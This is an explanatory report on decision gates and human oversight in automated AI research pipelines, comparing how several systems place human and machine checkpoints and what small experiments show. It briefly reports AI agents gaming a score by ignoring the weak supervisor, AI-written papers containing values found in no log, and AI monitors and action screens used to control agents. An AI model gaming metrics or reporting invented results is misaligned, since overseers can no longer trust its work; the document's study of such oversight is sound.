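# Staged decision gates in automated research pipelines

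## What is a decision gate in a research pipeline?

A decision gate is a fixed point in a project where work stops until someone decides whether it should continue. Engineers and product developers have used gates for decades to keep control of expensive projects. Gates are now also used in research carried out by AI systems, which can take a project from a question to a written result with little human work in between. The gates determine where a person steps in.

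A pipeline here is a chain of research stages that AI mainly runs, from choosing a problem to reporting and using the result. A stage is the work between two decision points. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to the Robot Scientist programme, which two decades ago formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results in a loop. Current pipelines run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one research stage and chooses its own next action within it.

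AI already does a good share of the research at the companies that build it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August. As Yang Chen (2026) explains on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, "led" means that the AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise; the share was under 1% in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and that Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

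AP (2026) reported in November that an analysis by METR, an outside evaluation group, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

### An example pipeline

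Language models learn mostly from web pages, many of which are junk, so developers filter the text before training. Suppose an AI system is testing whether a new filter produces a better model than the current filter does.

The system begins by choosing a problem. It reads earlier work on filtering, comes up with several ideas and picks one, a small program that scores each page by how closely it resembles clear explanatory writing and keeps only the highest scorers. It then plans to train two small models of the same size, on the same amount of text and with the same computing power, using the old filter's text for one and the new filter's for the other. Both models will take the same tests. The plan also sets the number of repeat runs, because training starts from random numbers (a "seed" fixes which ones) and two models trained on identical data still get slightly different scores. A gain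 smaller than that spread is not evidence that the new filter is better.

Next the system writes the code, builds the two collections of text and trains the models, which is where most of the money goes in this example. It then compares the scores, checks whether chance or some other cause could explain the difference, and writes a report. The last stage is adoption, which means putting the result to use. Here the new filter becomes part of data preparation for the next full-size model, or other research starts to build on it.

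A pipeline can finish all of these stages and still be wrong. Ding and colleagues list some of the ways: a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, a citation to a paper that does not exist, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. In the example, a weak baseline would be unfiltered text instead of the filter in current use, because almost any filter would beat unfiltered text.

Picking a version after seeing the results is harder to spot. Suppose the system tries 20 versions of the filter, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report on only that version would look sound to a reader who did not know about the other 19.

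### The five parts of a gate

A gate consists of deliverables, criteria, a named decider, four possible decisions, and a rule that work stops until the decider chooses one.

The deliverables are the documents, data and code that a stage must hand to the gate. After the filter experiment, they would include the code, the seeds, the training logs, the draft report and the scores of every version the system tried, including failures. It helps to list these items by name. Among the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records that another researcher needs to reproduce a run. Those figures cover only what developers publish, and some surely keep more in-house. Even so, a decider at the gate could not find the 19 missing versions from the code alone.

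Criteria are the written tests the decider uses to judge the deliverables. Companies that use gates often divide these criteria into two kinds. Work that fails a "must meet" criterion cannot pass the gate, while reviewers score the "should meet" criteria and add up the points. For the filter, a comparison with the current filter is an obvious "must meet" criterion. A low running cost is a "should meet" criterion, because a large gain in test scores might make up for a higher cost. The criteria have to be written before the results are known, since otherwise the decider can choose criteria that fit the results.

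A gate is a human gate if a person makes the decision and a machine gate if software or an AI model does. Machine gates are strongest where an exact test exists. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof and accept or reject it, and Ding and colleagues argue that automated discovery earns trust when the decision rests on such a verifier rather than on the model's own opinion. Software can also rerun an experiment to check whether it gives the same numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can replicate a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. No comparable checker exists for whether the filtering question was worth asking.

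A human gate needs a particular person's name on it. If "the team" is responsible, a project can drift onward because nobody objected.

The decider has four options:

- **Go**: the project continues to the next stage.
- **Stop**: the project ends.
- **Hold**: the project waits, for instance until chips are free or another result comes in.
- **Redo**: the system repeats the last stage.

A go decision normally covers only the next stage, and it can carry limits such as a maximum computing budget. Each redo gives a useless filter another chance to pass by luck. With the 5% figure from above, the chance that it passes at least once in a first attempt and three redos is about 19%. A careful decider therefore counts the attempts and asks for stronger evidence as the number grows.

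Unlike a meeting or a progress report, a gate stops work until there is an explicit decision to continue. In an AI pipeline, the natural place to enforce this rule is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs its steps in order. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes the harness as the layer that supplies constraints and control points. A harness can withhold access to the training chips until the decision is recorded, so the stop does not depend on the model following an instruction to wait.

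### Other forms of oversight

People use several other methods to supervise AI research, and it is easy to confuse them with gates.

Continuous monitoring runs alongside the work, which continues unless the monitor detects a problem. Single-action approval requires a person or program to permit an individual command, such as deleting a file or spending money, before the system carries it out. Anthropic's internal screening has features of both. KSL reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that a screen checked every action in advance. The screen blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in a month.

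Those checks, though numerous, apply to individual commands. Every command in the filter experiment could be harmless and permitted even if the experiment compares the new filter with the wrong baseline. At a gate, the decider reviews the whole stage at once.

A triggered pause also stops the work, but it happens when a warning sign appears, not at a fixed point in the pipeline. The system might pause when its own uncertainty passes a threshold, or when training costs run over budget. These pauses interrupt people less often than gates do, but they miss errors that produce no warning sign. An unfair comparison, for example, tends to run smoothly and show a large, welcome gain, so it would not trigger a pause.

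Review after the fact, such as journal refereeing of a finished paper, can correct the record but cannot recover the computing time. By then, the new filter may already have affected a full-size model.

### False go and false stop

A decider can make two kinds of error. A false go lets through work that should have ended, such as a filter whose apparent benefit was luck, and a false stop ends work that should have continued, such as a filter that looked odd in theory but would have helped. False goes are often discovered later, when the next model turns out no better than the last, but false stops mostly stay hidden because nobody runs the project. An organisation that counts only the errors it can see will therefore tend to make its gates too strict.

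For a given quality of judgement, reducing either false goes or false stops increases the other. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 proposed filters work. A lenient gate that passes 80% of the good filters and 20% of the bad ones produces 80 correct goes, 180 false goes and 20 false stops. A stricter gate that passes 50% of the good filters and 5% of the bad ones produces 50 correct goes, 45 false goes and 50 false stops.

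The strict gate avoids 135 false goes but adds 30 false stops. It is the better choice if one false stop does less than 4.5 times as much harm as one false go (135 divided by 30). The harm from a false go depends on the next stage. A bad idea that enters a short trial wastes a few hours of computing, while a bad filter that enters the main training run may damage a model that took months to build. The same organisation can therefore reasonably be lenient at an early gate and strict at a late one.

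The other option is better judgement, which lowers both kinds of error at once. More complete deliverables and a more skilled decider can both improve judgement.

### The four main gates

A pipeline has four natural places for a gate, where either the kind of work changes or the next step is hard to undo. In the filter example, they are as follows.

| Gate | Where work stops | Deliverables | What the decider settles |
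|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Before the system plans an experiment | A short list of ideas, with earlier work and expected benefit for each | Whether this filter is worth studying at all |
| Experiment launch | Before training begins | The plan, the code, a cost estimate and the smallest gain that will count | Whether the comparison is fair and worth its price |
| Interpretation | After the runs, before the system reports a conclusion | All scores, seeds and logs, with a draft conclusion | Whether the results support the claim |
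| Adoption | Before the filter enters the next full-size training run | The final report, repeat runs and a list of side effects | Whether to build on the result |

These decisions require different knowledge, and passing one gate does not imply passing the next. Suppose the new filter really does raise test scores, so the claim passes the interpretation gate. But a filter that favours explanatory prose may also remove most of the everyday conversation on the web, and a model trained on what remains could be worse at talking to people. That would be a reason to stop at the adoption gate, even though the research was sound.

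A gate's position also affects how much work it takes to fix an error. If the decider at launch notices the weak baseline, the system changes a line in its plan, but if the problem is only noticed at interpretation, the system has to repeat the training runs.

AI companies reserve much the same decisions for people. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use AI agents, OpenAI writes that its staff still choose what to work on and which ideas and findings to follow up, and that people also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is a weaker arrangement than a set of gates, because a person can have the authority to decide even if the work has no fixed point where it must wait for them.

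### Origin of the idea

Phased approval arose in large mechanical and chemical engineering projects, particularly from the 1940s on. In 1958 the American Association of Cost Engineers set out four standard classes of cost estimate to match the successive phases of development and approval. NASA adopted phased planning in the 1960s and required projects to meet criteria at a review before entering the next phase. Robert Cooper, a Canadian researcher on product development, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1990 article, *Stage-Gate Systems*. His model took a new product from idea to market launch through a series of stages with a gate before each, and he compared the gates to quality checks on a production line. Every gate had deliverables, criteria and an outcome of go, kill, hold or recycle, which are the four decisions above under slightly different names. Unlike NASA's reviews, Cooper's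 gates also considered whether customers would want the product. Many manufacturers adopted the model, though at some the gates later became formalities.

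## Where do automated research systems stop for a human decision?

Automated research systems stop for people at different points, and some run from the first idea to the finished paper without stopping. The best-known of these is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, which turns machine-learning ideas into experiments and then into papers. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists no human gates for the second version of The AI Scientist and points out that the same model proposes and evaluates the hypotheses. People can still reject the finished paper. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports that a workshop accepted one of three papers the system had produced. But by the time people review a paper, the experiments have already used their computing time, and an early mistake may have affected everything after it.

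Other developers put people at one or more of the four gates.

### Problem choice

At this gate a person reads a list of proposed studies and decides which of them deserve an experiment.

CodeScientist, from the Allen Institute for AI, relied on an expert to choose among its ideas. The system combined pairs of research papers to produce about 2,000 ideas for experiments on AI agents in simulated worlds, each with a hypothesis, measures, baselines and a design for a small pilot. The expert read through a sample until they had found 50 ideas that looked workable and different enough from one another, and wrote a few sentences on each. In one comment, the expert suggested using a language model to grade the answers, because exact text matching would penalise correct answers with different wording.

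A short description is enough to catch an idea that repeats another or that the system could never build, but it can't show whether the code will later do what was proposed. Jansen and colleagues found that most of the ideas were close copies or mechanical variations, such as applying a known method to one more benchmark. An automatic similarity filter still let many duplicates through, so the expert had to remove them by hand.

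CodeScientist ran each idea five times at an average of $4.23 a run, so approving a bad idea cost only about $21, while rejecting a good one might have lost a discovery.

Some systems score their own ideas, but the scores may be too close to tell the ideas apart. In *Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read 434 papers on using communication signals to sense drones. The agents then generated 70 ideas and scored them on eight criteria, including novelty and feasibility. The top five scored between 9.73 and 9.86. Unless such scores are extremely repeatable, a gap of 0.13 is weak evidence of which idea is best. The researchers, who had worked in the field for years, reviewed the top idea and approved it.

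Liu and colleagues' AutoResearchClaw has 23 stages and several modes, from full autonomy to human approval at every stage. It can also pause when its uncertainty is high. In "Gate-Only" mode, it stops at three fixed points: literature screening (stage 5), experiment design (stage 9) and final quality review (stage 20). At literature screening, a person decides which papers the system will draw on and can notice, for example, that an important earlier study is missing. Three AI agents with different roles then generate the hypotheses through debate at stage 8. The person does not choose the hypothesis and can first object to it when reviewing the experiment design.

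NORA, a system for research on geographic data, asks its user to approve an idea before it gathers data. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of crime prediction in Atlanta in which the system produced twelve ideas, cut them to six and merged the best three into one proposal, which the researcher approved. Approving one proposal is easier than choosing from twelve ideas, but it gives the user less chance to rescue a good idea that the system dropped.

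### Experiment launch

At launch, a person reviews the experiment's plan, and in some systems its code, and decides whether the experiment is fair, safe and worth its cost.

PACE-SIMS has the strictest launch gate of these systems because its experiments destroy what they measure. It controls an instrument that fires ions at a sample and identifies the particles that come off. A measurement with the wrong settings permanently uses up that spot on the sample (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026, *PACE-SIMS*).

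A researcher reviews each study twice before it starts. The researcher first checks whether the planned measurements would answer the scientific question. Once the researcher approves the plan, an AI agent turns it into a program, and the researcher checks whether the program is safe to run, starting with its safety limits. The researcher then launches the run by hand. Separate software enforces the approved limits, so the agent cannot loosen them later.

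The plan also contains checkpoints at which the agent decides. After each measurement it can do one of four things:

- accept the result and continue;
- correct a setting and measure again at a spare spot;
- repeat the measurement once with the same settings;
- hold the run and call a person.

These match the go, redo and hold decisions. The agent can stop the whole run only if the operator authorized it to in advance.

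Ievlev and colleagues tested the system on four thin films of tungsten oxide. The approved plan used one setting for all four, but it was wrong for three of them. Reviewers could not have known this at the launch gate, before the data came in. The agent noticed the problem at the checkpoints and corrected the setting each time. When the ion source failed during one measurement, the agent repeated the measurement at a spare spot. The signal was about 30% too weak, so the agent held the run until an operator had realigned the source.

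AutoResearchClaw's launch gate comes before the system writes any code, so a reviewer can catch a bad design there but not a bug. On one topic, human guidance before the experiment cut the design from 240 combinations of conditions to a feasible 60 and specified the statistical tests. Software checks for some of the remaining problems, such as results typed directly into the code and supposedly different methods with identical code. A small pilot also checks whether scores differ between conditions at all.

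After an expert comments on an idea, CodeScientist writes the plan and the code and runs the experiment without stopping for human approval. Each experiment is limited to $10 and six hours. Only 41% of the runs finished successfully, but the failures were affordable at about $4 each. A spending limit would protect PACE-SIMS much less, because a sample cannot be restored once it has been used.

An automated gate can also control whether a training run starts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery in models. Before each training run, the agent must write a short paper describing its method without any results. One AI monitor checks the code for forbidden data sources, and another checks that the code matches the paper. The approval applies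 only to that exact code, and the scoring program rejects any unapproved version. Because the paper is frozen before the results arrive, the agent cannot invent a new rationale to fit them.

An error can get past a gate placed close to it. NORA needs permission to download very large files or data that requires a login, and to replace missing data with synthetic data. In the Atlanta study, NORA could not download the crime records, so it reported the gap and the researcher supplied the real file.

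In another study, NORA estimated how high the ground floors of houses stand in a flood-prone New Jersey town. It took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a free public map, and did not detect that many buildings were missing. As a result, it missed about 80 usable street photographs, and the gap affected every later statistic. The data checkpoints cover permission and fabrication, but none of them requires anyone to check whether a permitted dataset is complete.

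### Interpretation

At the interpretation stage, a person reviews the results and a draft conclusion and decides whether the results support the conclusion. Wrongly approving it lets a false claim into the literature or later experiments.

How much the person can catch depends heavily on what the system gives them to review. CodeScientist flagged 19 of its 50 ideas as having interesting results. Three outside researchers read the papers the system had written, and a majority judged 13 of them sound and at least slightly new. One of CodeScientist's own developers then read the code and logs and reran the experiments with more data, and only six findings held up.

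Three of the rejected effects disappeared in the larger reruns. Another paper reported that an agent did better when it built a graph of its surroundings and checked the graph before using it. In the code, both this agent and the one it was compared with picked actions at random and never used the graph. If the developer's verdicts are right, someone deciding from the papers alone would have accepted seven bad findings out of 13.

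The other 31 ideas never reached a reviewer because an AI model had rated their results uninteresting. Some of them may have been stopped wrongly.

In Gate-Only mode, AutoResearchClaw makes its main decision about the results without a person. At stage 15, it chooses whether to proceed, refine the experiment (up to ten times) or change direction (up to twice). The human gate comes five stages later, after the system has drafted and revised the paper.

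Reviewing the finished paper is late for some errors. In one fully automatic run, the system compared eight ways of testing a model on data held back from training. All eight gave the same result, a bias of zero, so the comparison was meaningless. The system's number checker passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements from the logs. A person who looked at the results before the writing began could have ordered a new experiment, while an editor of the finished paper could only have made the lack of evidence clearer.

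NORA has a gate between analysis and writing, where its user must approve a report of the findings before the system turns them into a paper. The user can also give guidance during each round of AI review, and must approve the final submission. In the Atlanta study, a review found problems with the original argument, and the researcher chose to reframe the paper around what the results did support instead of trying to rescue the argument. This form of redo is useful because it keeps the work and narrows the claim.

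### Adoption

Most of these systems finish with a paper or a score, and someone else has to decide whether to use the result. That person needs to know whether the finding still holds outside the experiment. A mistake can damage a product or a large training run, and may be hard to trace.

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher is a good example of a result that did not carry over. Its task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The measure was the "performance gap recovered":

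(new model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score here is what the strong model gets when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and the new method reaches 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine AI agents for five days at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap on a chat dataset. Two human researchers had recovered 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting earlier methods.

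The results on other data were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The second method the team tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. The summary calls this the most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 in the original experiment.

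Wen and colleagues suspect they did not draw out the model's own preferences well enough. The method relies on those preferences to correct bad labels, and the researchers had tried only one simple way of obtaining them. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the method in general, but it is still enough reason not to adopt it. A small trial also uses far fewer resources than discovering the problem in a full training run.

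The person deciding whether to adopt a method also needs to see how it achieved its score. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak model. The researchers disqualified the entry. Its score might have looked excellent, but the method provided no information about learning from a weaker supervisor.

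Chen and colleagues later came closer to a production result by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers rejected attempts that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or made it more aware of being tested. But they measured only ten kinds of failure and did not test whether the gains would survive long further training on other tasks. Someone deciding whether to replace the normal training would need to know how the model does on other kinds of failure and whether the gains last.

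Google has used results from AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer provides instructions, starting code and a program that scores new code. Language models then propose changes, and the system keeps the correct versions with the highest scores. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of the computing power across Google's data centres.

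In this design, people exercise much of their judgement when they write the scoring program, before the search begins. Code can score well and still be a poor choice if the scoring program leaves out something that matters in use, such as rare failures or ease of maintenance. An adoption review therefore has to cover the scoring program as well as the winning code.

### How pAI-Econ-claude places its gates

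The most explicit reasons for where to place people come from pAI-Econ-claude, a system that helps economists build theories. Software can check the algebra in a finished theory, but it cannot confirm that the model describes the real market.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *pAI-Econ-claude*, divide the work into stages that run from refining the question to drafting the paper. Each stage saves its output in a file that people can inspect. Nine machine gates check these files for specific faults:

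| Part of the work | What the machine gates check |
|---|---|
| Background | Whether the idea is new, and whether its factual premises are true |
| Choice of model | Whether the model belongs to the family it claims, what it adds to that family, and whether its parts fit together |
| Results | Whether the propositions are more than restated assumptions, and whether the proofs have gaps |
| Writing | Whether the economic reading goes beyond the results, and whether the final mathematics holds |

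At each machine gate, a language model checks the output against a checklist. If it finds a fault, the system pauses and shows the researcher the reason, the severity and the stage to return to. The researcher can agree to redo the work from that stage, override the decision with a written reason, edit the output or end the run.

The system also has six scheduled human checkpoints, which come after the research question, the literature review, the proposals for a model, the model's basic elements, the propositions and the search for counterexamples. An optional numerical stage adds three more. At the proposals checkpoint, the researcher receives ideas from several AI agents, along with objections from a sceptical agent. The system does not settle the disagreement by a vote, because agreement among models would not prove that they were right.

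At the checkpoint on the model's basic elements, the system always stops until the researcher has chosen an equilibrium concept, the rule for what counts as a stable outcome in the model. Examples are Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, and competitive equilibrium, in which every buyer and seller takes the market price as given.

The choice of how to model firms' behavior can change every later result. In an invented market, two firms each pay $3 to make an item, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of items sold. If both firms take the price as given, they sell nine items in total at $3 each. If each firm instead chooses its quantity in response to the other's, the Nash equilibrium has each selling three items at $6. After a switch from one assumption to the other, any later claim about how a tax affects customers would need a new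 proof.

Three principles lie behind this design, and the cases above help to test them.

### Catch errors while they are visible

Zhu and colleagues argue that some errors, such as a model from the wrong family or a hidden assumption in a proof, leave no trace in finished work. A reviewer has the best chance of noticing them while the alternatives are still being considered.

One of the system's five test tasks included a deliberately false premise, that the US candy market is a monopoly. An ordinary AI assistant without gates accepted the premise and built a monopoly model. In the gated system, a machine gate flagged it, and the researcher agreed to switch to two competing firms before the modelling began.

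This supports early gates, though mainly because they reduce rework. An economist could probably also have spotted the monopoly in the finished paper, but by then the whole model would have depended on it. CodeScientist's random agents are a better example of a hidden error, since two of the three outside reviewers accepted that paper as sound. The developer found the problem by reading the saved code after the experiment had finished. A good record can therefore allow an error to be found later, although fixing it then means running the experiment again.

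A flagged problem may still go unfixed. On a task about education and China's household registration system, the machine gates flagged the risky assumptions, but serious errors still reached the final paper. The gated system also reduced a broad explanation, covering school quality, credit and barriers to migration, to a much narrower model. Two evaluators preferred the ungated paper on this task, although they preferred the gated one on the other four.

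Dividing work into fixed stages may have contributed to that narrowing. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did worse when people prescribed the research steps. The frozen papers that Chen and colleagues require may be a reasonable compromise, because they give a reviewer a record to check and still let the agent choose its method.

### Do not let a checker certify what it cannot verify

A language model that checks a proof can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. In pAI-Econ-claude, a "pass" therefore means only that the gate detected no fault of the kind it checks for. Zhu and colleagues reserve certification for fields with a reliable external test.

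The eight identical zeros in AutoResearchClaw show why the limits of a check matter. The number checker correctly verified that each figure came from a real run, but it could not verify that the figures answered the research question. Treating its approval as approval of the whole paper would have been a false go.

People can overestimate what a pass means even when they know the rule. On the education task, pAI-Econ-claude's developers at first preferred their system's more polished paper, but the blinded evaluators disagreed.

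The system pauses when a machine gate finds a fault and otherwise continues, even though a pass does not certify the work. Six of the nine machine gates have no scheduled human checkpoint at the same stage. If one of these six misses an error, the work continues as if it had been formally approved, at least until the next human checkpoint. The label "not certified" helps only if the person at that checkpoint remembers it and rechecks the work.

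Machine approval is easier to defend when the criteria are measurable. In the PACE-SIMS study, 21 of 35 measurements met every numerical criterion, and the agent let them through unchanged. The researchers later found that the agent's estimates of how fast the beam wore away each film were within about 1% of separate measurements it had not been given.

### Put people where reversal is costliest

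Human attention is limited, so Zhu and colleagues focus it on the decisions that are hardest to undo. A wrong equilibrium concept can invalidate every proposition after it, while an exaggerated sentence in the conclusion is easy to correct at any time.

The logic is sound, but Zhu and colleagues' tests provide little direct evidence for the unconditional stop. In the candy study, the useful changes came from pauses that machine gates triggered. One change corrected the monopoly premise, and the other corrected a false claim that every shopper who switched products would benefit from simpler labels. The researchers report no case in which the stop at the equilibrium concept prevented an error.

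The cost of reversal is also only part of the calculation. A human gate saves more than it costs if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *a*

where *p* is the chance that the work contains a serious error, *c* is the chance that the person catches it, *L* is the extra cost of fixing it later and *a* is the cost of the review. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an error that would waste 40 hours, and the reviewer would catch it half the time. The gate saves two hours on average, so a one-hour review is worthwhile. If the reviewer would catch the error only one time in ten, the average saving falls to 24 minutes and the same review costs more than it saves. It would then pay off only if the error wasted more than 100 hours.

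CodeScientist can manage without a launch gate because testing an idea costs only $21. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, $21 buys about eight minutes of review. Even a perfect reviewer would have to work faster than that for a gate to save money, unless bad experiments also created a lot of work later.

It also shows what went wrong with NORA's map, which was missing buildings. At the start, a person with a complete list of properties could have easily found and added them. By the end, the error had affected the entire study and was hard to fix. A good place for a gate is often just before an error would start to spread, even if the decision there looks routine.

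Developers can also make failed steps easier to recover from. PACE-SIMS sets aside spare spots on each sample before a run begins. A failed measurement still destroys its spot, but the agent can try again elsewhere, and the researcher does not have to approve every measurement.

### Systems compared

The table covers the first three gates, because adoption usually happens outside the system.

| System | Problem choice | Experiment launch | Interpretation |
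|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | No human gate | No human gate | No human gate |
| CodeScientist | Expert picks ideas and comments on them | No human gate; software limits cost and time | Experts review flagged papers; one also checks the code |
| AutoResearchClaw (Gate-Only mode) | Person approves the reading list; AI forms the hypotheses | Person approves the plan | AI decides whether to proceed; person reviews the finished draft |
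| PACE-SIMS | Researcher sets the question | Researcher approves the plan and program, then starts the run | AI agent judges each measurement; researcher directs the analysis |
| NORA | User approves the idea | User approves restricted downloads and synthetic data | User approves the report and the submission |
| pAI-Econ-claude | Researcher reviews the question and literature | Researcher chooses the equilibrium concept | Researcher reviews propositions and counterexamples |
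| Wireless research system (Guo and colleagues) | Researchers approve the idea | Researchers and AI validators examine the model and method | Researchers approve the final claims |
| Weak-to-strong researcher (Wen and colleagues) | Researchers set the problem and starting directions | No human gate | Software scores the methods; researchers disqualify cheating |
| Alignment training system (Chen and colleagues) | Researchers choose the failures and benchmarks | AI monitors approve the code | Software scores the methods; AI looks for cheating afterwards |
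| AlphaEvolve | Programmer sets the task and writes the scoring program | No human gate for each new version | Scoring program ranks the results |

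## Does the research get better when people decide at gates?

Papers from automated research systems seem to get better when people step in at gates. But the experiments are small, and most test the advice a person gives at a gate more than the decision to continue or stop. A clean test would run each project twice with the same AI model and budget, once with gates and once without. Outside experts would judge the papers, code and logs without knowing which runs had gates. None of the comparisons below meets all of these conditions.

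### Seven levels of intervention

The most detailed comparison uses AutoResearchClaw, the system with 23 stages. Liu and colleagues ran it on ten machine-learning topics in each of seven modes, for 70 runs. Each finished paper received a quality score from 1 to 10 and counted as accepted if it scored at least 5.

Thirteen of the 70 runs produced no valid paper, and the published acceptance rates exclude them. Those failures matter to anyone starting a project, so the last column below shows accepted papers out of all ten topics. Mean quality covers valid papers only.

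| Mode | Where guidance enters | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean quality | Published acceptance rate | Accepted out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final review | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| CoPilot | The same three points, plus hypotheses, analysis of results and paper draft | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
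| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, paper draft, final review | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

Three gates raised the number of accepted papers from two to five, and six targeted interventions raised it to seven. Counting the failed runs changes the result most for Post-Experiment, which goes from tied with Gate-Only to two papers behind.

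With only ten topics, luck could produce some of these gaps. If two modes were equally good and their runs independent, a gap at least as wide as two against five would appear about 35% of the time, so the evidence for the three gates alone is weak. A gap at least as wide as two against seven would appear about 7% of the time, which makes the CoPilot result suggestive.

Stopping more often did not produce better papers. Step-by-Step stopped at all 23 stages and had five papers accepted, two fewer than CoPilot. Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the extra stops were bare approvals, which added noise but no information. But every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should also have received CoPilot's advice, except at some extra pauses CoPilot makes when it is uncertain. It is hard to see why approving the other stages as well would lower a paper's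 quality by two points. Some of that gap may also be luck.

The number of interventions is also unclear. Liu and colleagues list 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in their results table, but 19 and 29 in the text. The extra pauses might explain some of the difference between CoPilot's two figures, but the paper does not reconcile them. If the numbers in the text are right, CoPilot needed about two-thirds as many interventions as Step-by-Step, rather than about a quarter, and the result would be much weaker evidence for using only a few well-placed gates.

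### Why early and late gates fix different faults

Gate-Only, Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each have three interventions, so comparing them shows the effect of when people intervene. Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each led to three accepted papers, while Gate-Only, which has gates before and after the experiment, led to five. A difference of two papers is weak evidence, but there is a good reason to expect it.

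Before an experiment, a person can cut a design that would not finish in time or add a missing comparison. The system can still overstate the results when it writes the paper, which may be why early guidance alone raised mean quality only from 4.03 to 4.28.

After the experiment, a person can make the claims match the data but cannot supply data the system never collected. Eleven of the 13 invalid runs failed at the drafting stage, where AutoResearchClaw does not write a paper without usable results. Some lacked a software package, some could not load their dataset, and others involved more work than the time limit allowed.

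Post-Experiment also produced two fewer valid papers than Full-Auto, although the two modes work the same way until the results are in. Most of that difference is probably chance, which suggests roughly how much the other numbers could change if someone repeated the test.

The clearest example of the two kinds of fault comes from a topic about which version of cross-validation works best for choosing between models when data is scarce. Cross-validation is a way of estimating how well a model will do on new data. A researcher splits the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. In the "leave-one-out" version, each part is a single example, so the model needs a separate training run for every example.

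On this topic, the Full-Auto run reported a bias of zero for all eight versions and still passed the number checker. Another software check had detected that the conditions were identical and issued a warning, but the run continued. The paper scored 4.0.

In CoPilot mode, the system had guidance to check that the versions gave different results, check that leave-one-out would fit into the available time, and claim only what was in the logs. It compared nine procedures, found measurable differences and stated the run's limitations. The paper scored 8.0.

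The advice about different results had to come while the system could still change the experiment, and the advice about claims mattered once there were results to describe.

The developers could have caught the zeros without a person by turning the existing warning into a machine gate that stops the run when every condition gives the same result. A human gate is more useful for faults that nobody has written a check for. The guidance in this case also named the exact problem, which a researcher reviewing the plan for the first time might not have thought of.

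### Limits of the AutoResearchClaw test

Liu and colleagues scripted the expert interventions, which the system received at set stages, so no live person took part in the test. The results therefore show what good advice can do if it arrives on time, but not how often a busy researcher would give that advice or how long it would take. Ding and colleagues similarly complain that developers of research agents often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies or tracking the person's accuracy.

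The quality score may also come from AutoResearchClaw itself. In the cross-validation case, the reported scores of 4.0 and 8.0 match those from stage 20, the system's own final quality gate. If the same holds for the other topics, the system graded its own papers. Four of the modes fed guidance into stage 20, so the intervention could have affected the grading as well as the research.

AI did most of the grading in the project, and AI graders can reward the wrong things. In a separate test without human guidance, Liu and colleagues switched off the software that checks a paper's numbers against the logs. Accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained values that did not appear in any log.

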